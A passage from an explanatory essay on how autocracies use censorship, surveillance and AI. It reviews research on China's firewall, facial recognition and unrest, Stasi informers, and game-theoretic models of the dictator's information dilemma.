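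Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. It differs from the better-known Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something makes more people want to see it. Fewer people in China used Instagram after the block, but those who kept using it could now also reach everything else the firewall blocked, even if they had not previously been angry about censorship or interested in politics.

These results seem to conflict with Chen and Yang's, since their students also received VPNs and mostly ignored foreign news. Timing may be one reason, because the Hong Kong protests were major news just as the Instagram users crossed the firewall. The two studies also measured different things. Chen and Yang could see that students visited Twitter and Facebook but not what they read there, so they may have missed some political reading. And even a small share of several million new VPN users is a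 lot of people to start following an activist.

Both results make more sense if we suppose that people bypass censorship when the benefit they expect outweighs the burden in money, time and risk. Friction works by keeping the burden slightly greater than the benefit for most people. The free VPN removed almost all of the burden, but students who expected little from foreign news still had no reason to read it. The quizzes raised the expected benefit, first with a prize and later because students had learned what the news was worth. Blocking Instagram raised the benefit of bypassing censorship for people who cared only about their pictures. Much of the burden is finding and setting up a VPN, so once they had one, reading about politics added almost nothing to it.

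Censorship therefore fails when B rises above C for many people at once. This can happen when a government suddenly blocks something popular that has no good replacement. China avoided this problem with Facebook, which had a close Chinese substitute called Renren. Censorship can also fail when people urgently need to know something, even if the government has blocked nothing new.

The COVID-19 outbreak gave people an urgent need for information. In a 2022 study, Keng-Chi Chang, Hobbs, Roberts and Zachary Steinert-Threlkeld found that the crisis led more people in China to bypass the firewall and read foreign news. As after the Instagram block, they also looked at unrelated political material that the government had censored for years. In Stanford APARC's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*, Roberts calls such moments the "Achilles heel" of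 friction.

Knowing that censorship exists is not enough to make people try to get around it. More than 99 percent of the students in Beijing knew about it, and most still did not try. Visible censorship seems to matter when people realise that they are missing something in particular. In April 2016, for example, China blocked The Economist after it criticised the country's leaders, and students in the experiment who noticed the block spent much more time reading the magazine.

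People also need a way around the block. *Resilience to Online Censorship* (2020), a review by Roberts, argues that people can resist censorship only if they are aware of it, have a reason to seek information and have the means to get it. A government can take away the means by making censorship too hard for almost anyone to evade. Myanmar's military did this when it cut off mobile data in 2021, and protests fell. The shutdown was as sudden and visible as the Instagram block, but a VPN doesn't work without an internet connection.

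Censorship can also fail without bringing down the regime. Neither the Instagram block nor the pandemic brought China's government close to collapse. Some people who crossed the firewall in 2020 may even have come to think better of their government after reading how badly the virus was spreading in democracies.

### Rulers who prefer spin to terror

The economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman argue in *Informational Autocrats* (2019) and *Spin Dictators* (2022) that dictators have increasingly moved from terrorising citizens to persuading them, which would explain why rulers want censorship that people barely notice. Rulers such as Stalin made their violence public to frighten others. A "spin dictator", such as Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew or Vladimir Putin in his early years in power, instead tries to convince people that the government is competent. He holds elections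 he expects to win, tolerates a few critical publications and hides much of his repression.

In the theory, most citizens cannot directly tell whether their ruler is competent, but a smaller, better-informed group can. The ruler has to buy that group's silence or censor it, while using propaganda to claim success. Open violence would damage the ruler's image, because a competent and popular leader should not need it. Obvious censorship may also make people wonder what the government has to hide, so less obvious methods such as friction and flooding suit this kind of ruler well.

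Chen and Yang's experiment supports part of this theory. Censorship kept students' opinion of the government higher than it would otherwise have been, partly because they didn't realise how much they were missing. The study of 3G networks, which Guriev also co-wrote, similarly found that online censorship seemed to protect governments' reputations.

China fits the theory less well, even though most of the evidence on friction and flooding comes from there. The Communist Party does not hold national elections that another party could win, and it repressed Uyghurs in Xinjiang through mass detention. It uses the methods of a spin dictatorship on most citizens and fear on those it considers dangerous.

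Rulers can also return to fear when persuasion stops working. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia blocked Facebook and Instagram, forced independent broadcasters off the air and introduced prison sentences of up to 15 years for spreading "false information" about the army.

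## Does digital surveillance prevent unrest?

Digital surveillance probably prevents some unrest, but far from all of it. The best evidence comes from China. When conditions there favoured unrest, it rose less in areas where the police had more facial recognition. But China still has thousands of protests a year. Much less is known about the other countries buying similar systems.

Censorship limits what citizens can learn and tell each other, while surveillance lets the government learn about them, including where they go and whom they talk to. In Granovetter's terms, surveillance could help the police find the few people with the lowest thresholds, who would otherwise start a protest.

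### Stopping opposition before it forms

In *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, Dragu and Lupu (2021) argue that technology is most useful to autocrats before opponents have organised. They distinguish preventive repression, which stops opponents from organising, from reactive repression, such as shooting at a crowd. Phones and the internet make it easier for the opposition to organise, but also for the government to watch them. Dragu and Lupu built a mathematical model to find out which side gains.

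In the model, the government chooses how much effort, r, to put into prevention, and the opposition chooses how much effort, p, to put into organising. S(r) is the chance that prevention works. G(p) is the chance that the opposition brings down the regime if prevention fails. The regime therefore falls with probability [1 − S(r)] × G(p). Better technology makes both kinds of effort easier.

The government does more to prevent unrest when the opposition tries harder to organise, because prevention is then more valuable. But more prevention makes organising more likely to fail, so the opposition does less of it. Easier surveillance therefore increases prevention directly, while easier organising increases it by making the government more worried. Dragu and Lupu conclude that better technology leads to more preventive repression, and that this repression succeeds more often.

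Better prevention doesn't necessarily make the regime safer. Suppose new technology raises the chance that prevention works from 50 to 80 percent, but also raises the opposition's chance of winning when prevention fails from 20 to 40 percent. The regime's overall chance of falling drops from 10 to 8 percent. If the opposition's chance rose to 60 percent instead, the regime's overall chance of falling would rise to 12 percent. This pattern would fit Weidmann and Rød's finding that better-connected cities had fewer protests, but that protests there were more likely to continue once they began. It might also help explain why digital repression is associated with less protest but has no clear link to regime survival.

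Dragu and Lupu also point out that successfully preventing unrest makes a government look less violent. If nobody can organise a protest, the police have no protesters to kill, so a fall in killings doesn't necessarily mean the government respects human rights more.

### What human surveillance cost

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, is the usual example of thorough surveillance without modern technology. By 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time staff and more than 170,000 informers in a country of a little over 16 million people, or roughly one staff member for every 180 people and one informer for every 95. Some estimates are far higher, such as the one informer for every 6.5 people quoted in slides by Malfetano (2024), but that figure includes part-timers.

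The Stasi's informers were ordinary citizens who kept their jobs and secretly reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2020) studied how this affected East German society. The Stasi's regional offices followed different strategies, so neighbouring counties on either side of a regional border could have quite different numbers of informers. After reunification, people in counties where the Stasi had used more informers trusted each other and public institutions less. They also had lower incomes and more unemployment, and fewer were self-employed.

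IZA's *The Long Shadow of Stasi Spying*, a summary of an early version of the study, reports that election turnout would have been 1.8 percentage points higher without the spying. Counties with more spies also produced fewer patents and lost more of their population. The surveillance failed to prevent the mass protests of 1989 that helped end communist rule.

Digital surveillance may avoid some of this damage, because people do not have to suspect their friends. Xu (2022) compared digital surveillance in China with surveillance by people, using an experiment, a national survey and a natural experiment created by the 2015 explosion in Tianjin. Both kinds discouraged people from taking part in politics. But digital surveillance is less intrusive, and Xu expects it to spread quickly without much public resistance.

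But the deterrent may wear off. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that monitoring makes people in China follow everyday rules more closely, but that this effect weakens as people get used to being monitored and reconsider the risk of breaking the rules.

### More arrests and less welfare

Surveillance may also change how a government treats people who never protest. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) starts from the problem that a ruler can't easily tell determined opponents from people who are only mildly unhappy. Without that knowledge, the ruler can buy off the mildly unhappy with welfare and other public services, but has to provide them to everyone. If surveillance correctly identifies the determined opponents, jailing them is cheaper than providing those services.

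Xu tested this idea on the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese police surveillance system that began in 1998. Its first phase combined databases of residents with internet monitoring and identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If someone blacklisted for petitioning the authorities booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted local police, who sent officers to stop them.

About 40 of China's roughly 320 prefectures, the level of government between province and county, had finished this phase by 2005. Xu compared changes in spending in their counties with changes elsewhere. After 2005, counties with the completed system spent between 3.6 and 11.6 percent more on the police and courts, depending on the statistical method. Their spending on welfare and agriculture still grew, but more slowly than in other counties. The shortfall in spending on public services was about 60 percent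 larger than the increase in security spending, so the police budget alone can't explain the shortfall.

The second phase added street cameras, which 660 pilot counties installed between 2008 and 2012. Known political detentions rose by about 0.1 per county per year. The average was 0.13, so the number nearly doubled, but the increase was only about 66 known detentions a year across all the pilot counties. Human rights groups compile these records and probably miss many cases. Jailing one organiser can also prevent a protest by hundreds of people.

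By 2017 the difference between pilot counties and the rest had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most active dissidents, or that people had learned to hide. Other counties may also have installed similar cameras by then, since the pilots were meant as a demonstration for the rest of China.

This fits the theory that surveillance replaces general spending with targeted repression. But Xu measured spending and arrests rather than protests, and some of the people the police detained might never have protested.

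### Targeted killing in Syria

Syria illustrates what surveillance does after a government has failed to prevent unrest. An uprising against Bashar al-Assad's government in 2011 became a civil war. For *Repression Technology*, Gohdes (2020) used a computer to classify reported killings as either targeted at particular people or indiscriminate. The targeted share was higher where people had more internet access and lower where the government restricted it. In an early version of the analysis, Gohdes (2014) estimated that about one in four killings in provinces with full access was targeted.

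Gohdes attributes this to the information people reveal when they go online, which can help a government find particular opponents, especially in areas it doesn't fully control. In a CPH Tech Policy Brief on her later book, she adds that digital surveillance mattered less where the government had its own people on the ground. A government that shuts down the internet therefore loses intelligence as well as money.

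But the shutdowns may not have caused the indiscriminate killing. Gohdes found that the Syrian government timed large shutdowns to coincide with military offensives, and shelling a neighbourhood kills indiscriminately with or without a shutdown. Shutdowns can also help hide violence, as Gohdes thinks happened in Iran in November 2019.

### Facial recognition and protest weather

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence on whether surveillance reduces unrest. The researchers searched almost three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found about 28,000 in which police and other public security agencies hired facial-recognition companies. One police department in Heilongjiang province, for example, ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

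The study measured unrest using GDELT, a database that automatically extracts events from news reports. It contained 9,267 events of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

It is hard to tell whether facial recognition prevents unrest. If the police buy it where they expect trouble, a simple comparison could make it look like a cause of unrest. Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather, which can affect unrest but which the police can't control. Bad weather can keep protesters at home, hinder the police or cause hardship that people then protest about.

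A statistical procedure searched 18 measures of local weather, including thunder, rainfall and visibility, for the combinations that best predicted unrest. The weather alone predicted little. It mattered more on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China, presumably because more people were then ready to protest, so the procedure also took unrest elsewhere into account. The result was a measure of how favourable each prefecture's weather had been to unrest in each quarter.

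The question was whether favourable weather led to less unrest where the police already had more facial recognition. In simplified form, the model was:

unrest = a × AI + b × weather + c × (weather × AI)

AI is the amount of facial recognition the police had bought by the previous quarter. The full model also adjusted for lasting differences between prefectures and for nationwide changes. If c is negative, favourable weather increases unrest less where the police have more of the technology.

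The estimate for b was 0.92 and the estimate for c was −0.23. In a prefecture with an average amount of facial recognition, a one standard deviation improvement in the weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. In a prefecture with one standard deviation more facial recognition, the same change in weather raised unrest by 0.69 standard deviations, a quarter less. The estimate for c was borderline statistically significant in this version and somewhat clearer after adjusting for population.

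Increasing facial recognition and high-resolution cameras together by a similar amount cut the effect of the weather by at least half. Adding cameras alone made no detectable difference. This makes sense because video only identifies people if a person or software can recognise their faces, and a police force can install far more cameras than its officers can watch.

To check whether prefectures that bought facial recognition were simply better governed, Beraja and colleagues looked at AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools. It did not significantly weaken the effect of the weather. Past unrest did not matter either, and adjusting for police hiring left the main result almost unchanged. Still, the police did not buy the technology at random. A force that bought it may also have recruited more informers or tapped more phones, for example.

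We can't tell from the study whether facial recognition deterred people from protesting, helped the police detain organisers or helped them break up gatherings early. The study also measured only the unrest that varied with the weather. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

Facial recognition also seems to have saved labour. A year after buying it, police departments were hiring fewer people, and more of their new recruits worked at desks rather than on patrol. The Stasi, by contrast, needed more staff and informers to watch more people.

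The companies also benefited. Within two years of their first police contract in a place with above-average recent unrest, they had released about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 49 percent. These included products for commercial customers, and the companies became about three times as likely to start exporting. The government's demand for control helped pay for new technology, whereas George Shultz had expected political control to hold technology back. But the number of products is a poor measure of their quality, and Beraja and colleagues describe most of them as small advances.

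The biggest weakness of the study is its data on unrest. GDELT counts only what journalists report. If prefectures with more facial recognition also had stricter censorship, the technology would appear to prevent protests that had only gone unreported. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors generally leave local unrest alone, but that is hard to reconcile with King and colleagues' finding that censors concentrated on posts about collective action. A better reply is that the counts were very similar to those of Radio Free Asia, which the Chinese government does not control. However, Radio Free Asia's reporters also depend on what people inside China can tell them.

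"Unrest" here also includes more than protests, which were only about a quarter of the events. The rest were demands, such as calls for a change of policy, and threats, such as a threatened boycott. The results were similar for all three, which is some reassurance that they apply to protests.

### Why protests continue

China's many protests may seem odd if surveillance works. The main source on them is now the China Dissent Monitor, a project of the American organisation Freedom House. The Strategist, an Australian policy website, calls it the last public database of grassroots protest in China. The monitor recorded 3,704 events in 2024 and 5,343 in 2025, a rise of 44 percent (Freedom House, *China Dissent Monitor 2025*, 2026).

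In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) use the monitor's data to argue that surveillance has given the Communist Party less control than many people expected. Kevin Slaten, a co-author, leads the monitor.

The count has since fallen to 846 events between April and June, 45 percent fewer than a year earlier, according to Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026). Freedom House attributes much of the fall to censorship. In February the authorities told social media companies to remove or hide posts that "incite negative feelings", and protest posts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, then fell by about half. Fewer protests would also produce fewer posts, but the timing suggests that censorship played a large part.

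Part of the earlier rise, from 2024 to 2025, may also reflect an undercount in 2024, because a similar campaign at the start of that year reduced the information available to the monitor. Even in 2025, censors had deleted two-thirds of a sample of protest posts on Douyin. The monitor is good evidence that protests are common in China, but weaker evidence about whether they are becoming more common.

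Facial recognition could have prevented some protests in 2025 even if the total rose. If an economic slump doubled the number of protests that people would otherwise hold, and surveillance prevented a quarter of them, there would still be 50 percent more protests than before the slump. Something like this may have happened. In the four months before the 2026 Lunar New Year, protests over unpaid wages were up 60 percent on the year before. Freedom House links the increase to a slowing economy and firms that could not pay their workers.

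The type of protest probably matters too, and surveillance may reduce political protests more than economic ones. Homeowners led 36 percent of the events between April and June 2026, often in disputes with property managers, and workers led another 24 percent. Someone demanding back pay from an employer usually can't stay anonymous anyway, so facial recognition adds little risk. Facial recognition matters much more to someone organising against the party.

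Digital surveillance did not prevent China's "white paper" protests of 2022, in which anger about COVID-19 lockdowns turned into open criticism of the country's leaders. Freedom House has also recorded at least 28 cases since 2024 in which one person's death or suffering brought hundreds of people onto the streets. Nobody plans such protests far in advance, so the police have few organisers to identify beforehand.

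Carrozza and colleagues suspect that surveillance may even cause some unrest, because people who know the government is watching them may trust it less. Xu's work suggests that cameras damage trust less than informers do, but they may still do some damage.

The two datasets also cover different periods, since Beraja and colleagues' data end in 2020 and the monitor began in June 2022. It would be useful to test whether the recent slump led to fewer protests in prefectures where the police had more facial recognition, because the slump is a much bigger shock than bad weather.

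### Who gains from buying these systems?

Governments outside China are also using more digital repression. Feldstein and Joshi report that the average country's score on an index of digital repression rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. The number of countries above the average rose from 86 to 91, but this is less informative because it partly depends on how the scores are spread out. The index covers all kinds of digital repression, not just surveillance. Feldstein and Joshi think AI is a major reason for the increase because it makes large amounts of data cheaper to search, but the scores alone can't show this.

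Companies outside China also supply surveillance technology. The export deals that Beraja and colleagues collected include an Israeli sale to Brazil's federal police and a German sale to China. Chinese political prisoners have sued the American company Cisco over the networking equipment it supplied for the Golden Shield Project.

Carrozza and colleagues argue that partly democratic governments that are becoming more authoritarian have the most to gain from digital surveillance, more than established autocracies. China spent decades building its surveillance system on top of a large network of neighbourhood committees, local officials and police stations. Other governments can now buy much of the technology as a package. Carrozza and colleagues name Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Indonesia among the interested buyers.

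That argument is plausible, but China's experience also gives reasons to doubt it. If Chinese surveillance depends on its many local officials, a government without them will get less from the same equipment. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest in China, and governments that buy them also need good records to match faces against. Even Russia has connected only a small share of its cameras to AI.

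On the other hand, a government that still holds competitive elections may not need a system as thorough as China's. Xu gives the example of Venezuela, where several million people tried to remove President Hugo Chávez from office in 2004. The government obtained their names and, long before facial recognition was widely available, distributed them to officials in a simple searchable program called Maisanta. People on the list later earned about 5 percent less, and their employment rate fell by 1.3 percentage points.

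## Does fear hide what a ruler needs to know, and can AI reveal it?

Fear hides what people think from their ruler and from each other. AI can probably recover some of it from private messages and daily habits, which reveal things people would never say in public. But software that learns only from what frightened people publish will miss much of their discontent, especially in a crisis. AI may also make guarding against a revolt so cheap that a ruler can do it all the time, without knowing whether anyone is planning one.

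### The crowd in Palace Square

On 21 December 1989, Nicolae Ceauşescu walked onto a balcony in central Bucharest to condemn unrest in Timişoara. Party officials had assembled the crowd, and tens of thousands of Romanians had cheered him in the same square in 1968, so he had reason to expect applause. People jeered instead, and within four days he and his wife were dead. Film of the speech shows his shock, as Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024) note in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*

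Ceauşescu knew about the protests in Timişoara, but apparently not that people in the capital felt the same way. The economist Ronald Wintrobe explained this kind of mistake in 1998. The more people fear a ruler, he wrote, the less they will risk displeasing him, and so "the less the dictator knows what they are really thinking". He concluded that a more powerful dictator has more reason to be afraid. This is the information dilemma, the other problem that writers call the dictator's dilemma.

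Until then, the crowd had been practising what the economist Timur Kuran called preference falsification, which means publicly professing support that one does not feel. This misled other citizens as well as the ruler, because each Romanian who clapped made Ceauşescu look more popular to the neighbours than he was. In Granovetter's terms, nobody could see anyone else's threshold, so neither the secret police nor the dissidents could tell how close the country was to an uprising. Kuran used this to explain why the revolutions of 1989 surprised nearly everyone, including many who took part.

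### When to believe the applause

Wintrobe's conclusion doesn't necessarily follow, because a large security force also helps a ruler stop a revolt. Gehlbach and colleagues built a model to weigh this benefit against the loss of information.

In the model, a ruler is either popular or unpopular, and neither he nor the opposition knows which. Both start with the same estimate, p, of the chance that he is popular. They then watch something like a rally, where people always cheer a popular ruler and, out of fear, cheer an unpopular one with probability q. The more repressive the regime, the higher q is.

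The ruler next decides whether to mobilise his security forces, which lowers his payoff but guarantees that he survives. The opposition sees his decision and chooses whether to challenge him. Holding power is worth 1 to either side, and challenging lowers the opposition's payoff by k. A challenge succeeds only if the ruler is unpopular and has not mobilised.

If people jeer, everyone knows that the ruler is unpopular, so he mobilises and the opposition stays at home. If people cheer, the chance that he really is popular is

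p / (p + (1 − p)q)

The top of the fraction is the chance that the ruler is popular, in which case people always cheer. The bottom adds to this the chance that he is unpopular and people cheer anyway.

Suppose p is 0.3 and k is 0.4. The opposition will challenge a ruler who has not mobilised if he is more than 40 percent likely to be unpopular. It therefore holds back only if the applause makes him at least 60 percent likely to be popular, which requires q to be below about 0.29. At q = 0.5, he is only 46 percent likely to be popular (0.3/0.65), so the opposition challenges him unless he mobilises.

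The ruler now has two bad options: mobilise, perhaps against a threat that doesn't exist, or save the expense and accept a 46 percent chance of survival. In this example he should mobilise if it costs less than 0.54.

The dilemma is worst at middling levels of repression, the only levels at which the ruler can lose power in the model. Under mild repression, applause is fairly good evidence of support, so it deters the opposition. Under severe repression, applause is no evidence of support, but the security forces are already on the payroll and mobilising them costs little, so the ruler always mobilises them. In between, applause no longer convinces the opposition, but mobilising is still expensive enough that the ruler would rather trust the applause.

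As a numerical example, suppose the cost of mobilising falls as repression rises and equals 1 − q. The ruler then gambles on the applause whenever q is between 0.29 and 0.47. At q = 0.4, there is a 28 percent chance that he is unpopular, hears applause anyway and falls. His expected payoff, counting the cost of mobilising, drops from about 0.64 to 0.44 as q passes 0.29, and regains its earlier level only when q reaches 0.64.

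A ruler would still not be best off with no repression at all, because people would then say openly that they disliked him and he would have no forces ready. The middle range also disappears in this example if the ruler's initial chance of being popular is above about 47 percent. But Wintrobe's claim that more power always brings more insecurity is wrong in the model, because a sufficiently repressive ruler can be safe despite his ignorance.

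### How rulers found out before AI

Rulers have long tried to learn about discontent without letting it spread. One method is to allow some independent reporting. A ruler depends on officials who have good reason to hide their failures, and journalists can expose those failures. In 2009 Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin argued that rulers with plenty of oil need such reporting less because they can tolerate bad officials. The three found that the media were less free in countries with more oil, particularly in autocracies.

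China built an online system for reporting diseases after the SARS outbreak of 2003, but officials still controlled what was reported at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace 2022) describes how the authorities in Wuhan did not use the system. They punished Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned of an illness similar to SARS, and kept reporting "no new cases" until important local political meetings were over.

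Reporting that informs the ruler can also inform everyone else. The political scientist Peter Lorentzen argued in 2014 that China limited this risk by letting journalists investigate local officials but not national leaders, and by allowing less of this reporting when more people were discontented. A freer press may therefore be a sign only that the government feels secure.

Social media provides similar information in much larger amounts. In 2017 Qin, Strömberg and Wu examined the Weibo posts they later used to study how protests spread. They found millions of posts about protests and even more that accused officials of corruption. The posts helped predict particular protests and which officials would later face corruption charges. A government that read them could have acted early. But the posts also spread protests from city to city, so Beijing got larger waves of protest along with the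 information.

The criticism that survives censorship is also a poor sample of what people think. Talgatova (2026), in *Information Control in Autocracies*, cites research showing that Chinese censors are more tolerant of complaints about the government's performance than of challenges to the party's right to rule. The leadership can therefore learn much more about problems such as bad hospitals than about whether people want a different system. Some of the Weibo posts it reads also come from government-affiliated accounts. Qin and colleagues estimated that 600,000 of these accounts were active there, according to *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018), a paper on classifying text.

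Petitions and secret opinion polls are safer because only officials see them. But people may lie to a pollster if they suspect officials will read their answers, and a petition about a local official is useful only if it gets past that official. The Golden Shield surveillance system helped local police stop petitioners from travelling to Beijing, so it may have protected the leadership from protests while cutting off one of its sources of information.

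Elections can also help the ruler, even if he rigs them. Gehlbach and colleagues added an election to their model. The ruler decides in advance how unfair it will be, for example by choosing which opponents may stand and where observers may go. In the example with q = 0.5, his best plan is an election that he always wins if he is popular and wins 57 percent of the time if he is not. A victory raises the chance that he is popular from 46 to 60 percent, just enough to make the opposition hold back. His chance of surviving without mobilising rises from 46 to 77 percent.

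This works only because an unpopular ruler can lose, as Augusto Pinochet did in Chile's 1988 plebiscite. A certain victory would convince nobody. Elections can also make it worthwhile for a ruler to repress more, because they restore some of the credibility that public displays of support lose when people are afraid. In the model, the opposite happens when a repressive state is easy to build.

An election can also inform the ruler alone. *Authoritarian elections* argues that a strong but unpopular dictator will learn from the vote that he is unpopular, keep this to himself and stay in office through fraud.

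### Software that has never read dissent

Censorship software learns from examples of what people write. If people are afraid to write about a subject, the software has few examples of it and may not recognise it when they do write about it.

As Farrell (2023) explains in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, the political scientist Eddie Yang tested how much this matters by scoring 10 million Weibo posts with a model that a Chinese social media company had used to judge political sensitivity. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang reports that AI censorship became less accurate as repression increased. Accuracy fell most during political crises, when censors most need it and people began writing things they had previously kept to themselves.

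More data of the same kind barely helped, because it had the same gaps. Uncensored posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter helped much more. A government can therefore improve its censorship with speech from countries it does not control. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, Yang and Roberts (2023) argued that policymakers should pay more attention to this.

In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, the Hong Kong activist Nathan Law (2026) writes that foreign data is only a partial solution, because people inside China use slang and wordplay that rarely appear on Western platforms. He therefore advises Chinese people abroad to write plainly, so that censors don't learn these codes from their posts. He also reports that Chinese platforms still have people judge ambiguous posts after software has scanned them.

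Yang's result probably applies less to today's language models than to the system he tested, which was built to score posts for one company. A language model is trained on text about uprisings in many countries and can often work out an unfamiliar joke from its context. The Insider reports that Chinese systems now detect sarcasm and puns. How well a model interprets Chinese politics may still depend on how much of its training text came from state media.

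However, recognising dissent is different from measuring it. Suppose a city has a million people and perfect software finds the 1,000 who have criticised the government online. The other 999,000 may agree with the critics but be afraid to say so, or they may be content. Better software cannot distinguish these cases, because the difference lies in what people did not write. A language model could make censorship much more accurate and still leave the ruler as ignorant as Ceauşescu was about how many people oppose him.

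Farrell, Newman and Wallace expected AI to make rulers' ignorance worse. A leader's beliefs influence what an AI system looks for and what counts as success, so its results may repeat those beliefs. In a democracy, newspapers, courts and voters can expose such mistakes, but an autocrat has silenced most of the people who would do this. Their example is China's campaign against rural poverty, which Xi Jinping had presented as a triumph of big data and AI. Some officials had moved villagers into city apartments to improve the figures, and the villagers then fell back into poverty. Xi later questioned "uniform quantitative targets".

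This is a reasonable worry, but the evidence for it is thin. Farrell later described the essay's arguments as "plausibility claims". Officials were falsifying statistics long before AI, and although the poverty campaign shows that software failed to stop them, it doesn't show that software made the problem worse. Xi also eventually found out about the falsification.

The essay also argues that leaders will find it harder to notice policy mistakes once software deletes complaints about them. But software has to identify a complaint before deleting it, and it can count the complaints it deletes. Other citizens can't see the deleted posts, but the ruler can still learn how many there were if someone reports the count. The ruler loses more information later, when people learn that complaining is useless or dangerous and stop doing it.

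### What people reveal in private

Yang's experiment was about public posts, but a government with access to private data can learn from much more. In September 2025 a live broadcast caught Xi and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Law describes a WeChat user who joked about it in a private message to a colleague. The message vanished from the sender's phone and never reached the colleague, though it stayed visible in the desktop app.

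A system like this could give a ruler much better information than a public forum. If senders don't notice that their messages have vanished, they have no new reason to be afraid and may go on writing honestly. The government learns that somebody is mocking its leader, but the colleague never sees the message. This is the opposite of the shared awareness Clay Shirky thought Beijing feared, in which people discover how many others feel the same way.

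Reading private messages works only while people don't know about it. The WeChat user noticed, another user tested the same phrase, and the story ended up on X. Talgatova points out that monitoring can make people more cautious. Once people assume that the government reads their private messages, they may start to falsify their preferences there too. The ruler could then end up less informed than before, because people would no longer be candid in one of the last places where they had been.

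Behaviour is harder to fake than speech. Few people would keep buying things they can't afford, or travel to work at a factory that has closed, just to seem loyal. Carrozza and colleagues describe how payment systems, transport networks and smart city projects in China supply data for surveillance. Unpaid wages are a common cause of protest in China, so if wages stop arriving in the accounts of a factory's workers, the government can see a likely protest coming even if none of them has written about it. It also doesn't have to rely on the factory's managers or local officials, who might want to conceal the problem.

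Political opinions are less visible in such data. Someone who moves their savings abroad may distrust the government, or may simply have a child at a foreign university. To learn which patterns go with discontent, the software needs examples of what at least some people honestly think, and fear makes these hard to get. Secret surveys could provide some, if people believed their answers were anonymous.

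Private data is therefore likely to reveal more about people's circumstances than about their loyalties. It might still give a useful estimate of discontent across a whole province, because individual errors partly cancel out. Identifying the few people who would start a revolt is much harder, because real threats are rare and false alarms are common. Even when cameras and payment systems collect the data, officials seeking promotion may still distort what reaches the ruler by choosing what to report.

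### Two changes to the model

In the model, repressiveness determines both how much people hide and how easily the ruler can mobilise. AI could change one without changing the other.

Take the example with q = 0.5 again, and suppose that mobilising costs 0.6. The ruler trusts the applause and does not mobilise, because a 46 percent chance of keeping power is worth more to him than the payoff of 0.4 he would get from mobilising and surviving for certain. If AI cuts the cost to 0.2, he mobilises every time and survives for certain with a payoff of 0.8, though he knows no more about his popularity than before.

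Knowing the truth has also become less valuable to the ruler, because cheap repression is a substitute for information. When he mobilises after every rally, knowing the truth would save him the expense in the 46 percent of cases in which he is popular. That saving is worth about 0.09 if mobilising costs 0.2, but less than 0.01 if it costs 0.02.

It is unclear how far this has happened. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments hired fewer people after buying facial recognition. But Law says it is uncertain whether AI has much reduced the overall cost of what China calls "stability maintenance". He cites a Taiwanese estimate that this cost 1,332 billion yuan in 2019, more than the official military budget of 1,190 billion. The model also assumes that mobilised forces obey, but the Romanian army stopped obeying in 1989. And a ruler who can put down any revolt still needs accurate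 information to govern, such as news of the virus in Wuhan, which cheaper policing would not have provided.

The other change is that the ruler may learn things that the opposition does not. Gehlbach and colleagues' basic model assumes that both sides are equally ignorant. That was the case in Bucharest, where Ceauşescu and the crowd discovered the truth at the same moment, but it would not be if software read private messages and reported only to the government.

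Suppose mobilising costs 0.4, and software tells the ruler, but not the opposition, whether he is popular. Mobilising only when he is unpopular would not be a stable strategy, because the opposition knows he has the software and can see whether he mobilises. If he followed that rule, the opposition would infer that a ruler who didn't mobilise was popular, and would not challenge him. An unpopular ruler could then save the 0.4 by not mobilising either. But if unpopular rulers always did this, the opposition could no longer infer popularity from a failure to mobilise, and would go back to challenging.

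Neither side can follow a simple rule, so each has to be somewhat unpredictable. In this example, an unpopular ruler who hears applause bluffs 57 percent of the time and mobilises the rest of the time, which makes a calm ruler exactly 60 percent likely to be popular. The opposition challenges a calm ruler 40 percent of the time, so bluffing and mobilising leave that unpopular ruler equally badly off on average. *Calibrating the dictator's dilemma*, an AI-written check of the model's mathematics, reports that an appendix to the published version also gives the ruler private intelligence and finds that the players sometimes randomise.

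The software raises the ruler's expected payoff after a cheering rally from 0.60 to 0.78, but it also makes him less secure. Without it he would have mobilised every time and never lost power, whereas now he falls about 12 percent of the time because he sometimes bluffs to avoid mobilising. If mobilising lowered his payoff by 0.6 instead, he would have trusted the applause without the software and fallen 54 percent of the time, and the software would reduce this to 18 percent. Better information therefore protects rulers who could not sustain constant repression, but it may tempt those who could to take more risks.

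These results depend on what the opposition knows. If it doesn't know about the software, the ruler can mobilise whenever he is unpopular, relax whenever he is popular, and never fall. The same is true if he can mobilise unnoticed, perhaps by quietly detaining a few organisers, because the opposition then can't base its actions on whether he has mobilised.

AI could also let a ruler adjust how much people hide. In an early version of the model, Gehlbach and Luo (2022) found that the dilemma disappears if the ruler can set punishments to produce any level of self-censorship he likes. He could, for example, punish calls to overthrow him but not complaints about the trains. Software that reads every message could apply such a rule far more consistently than thousands of human censors. But citizens would have to understand the rule and believe that it would last. People who remember a sudden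 tightening of the rules, like China's in September 2013, may stay silent even when a ruler sincerely wants to hear from them.

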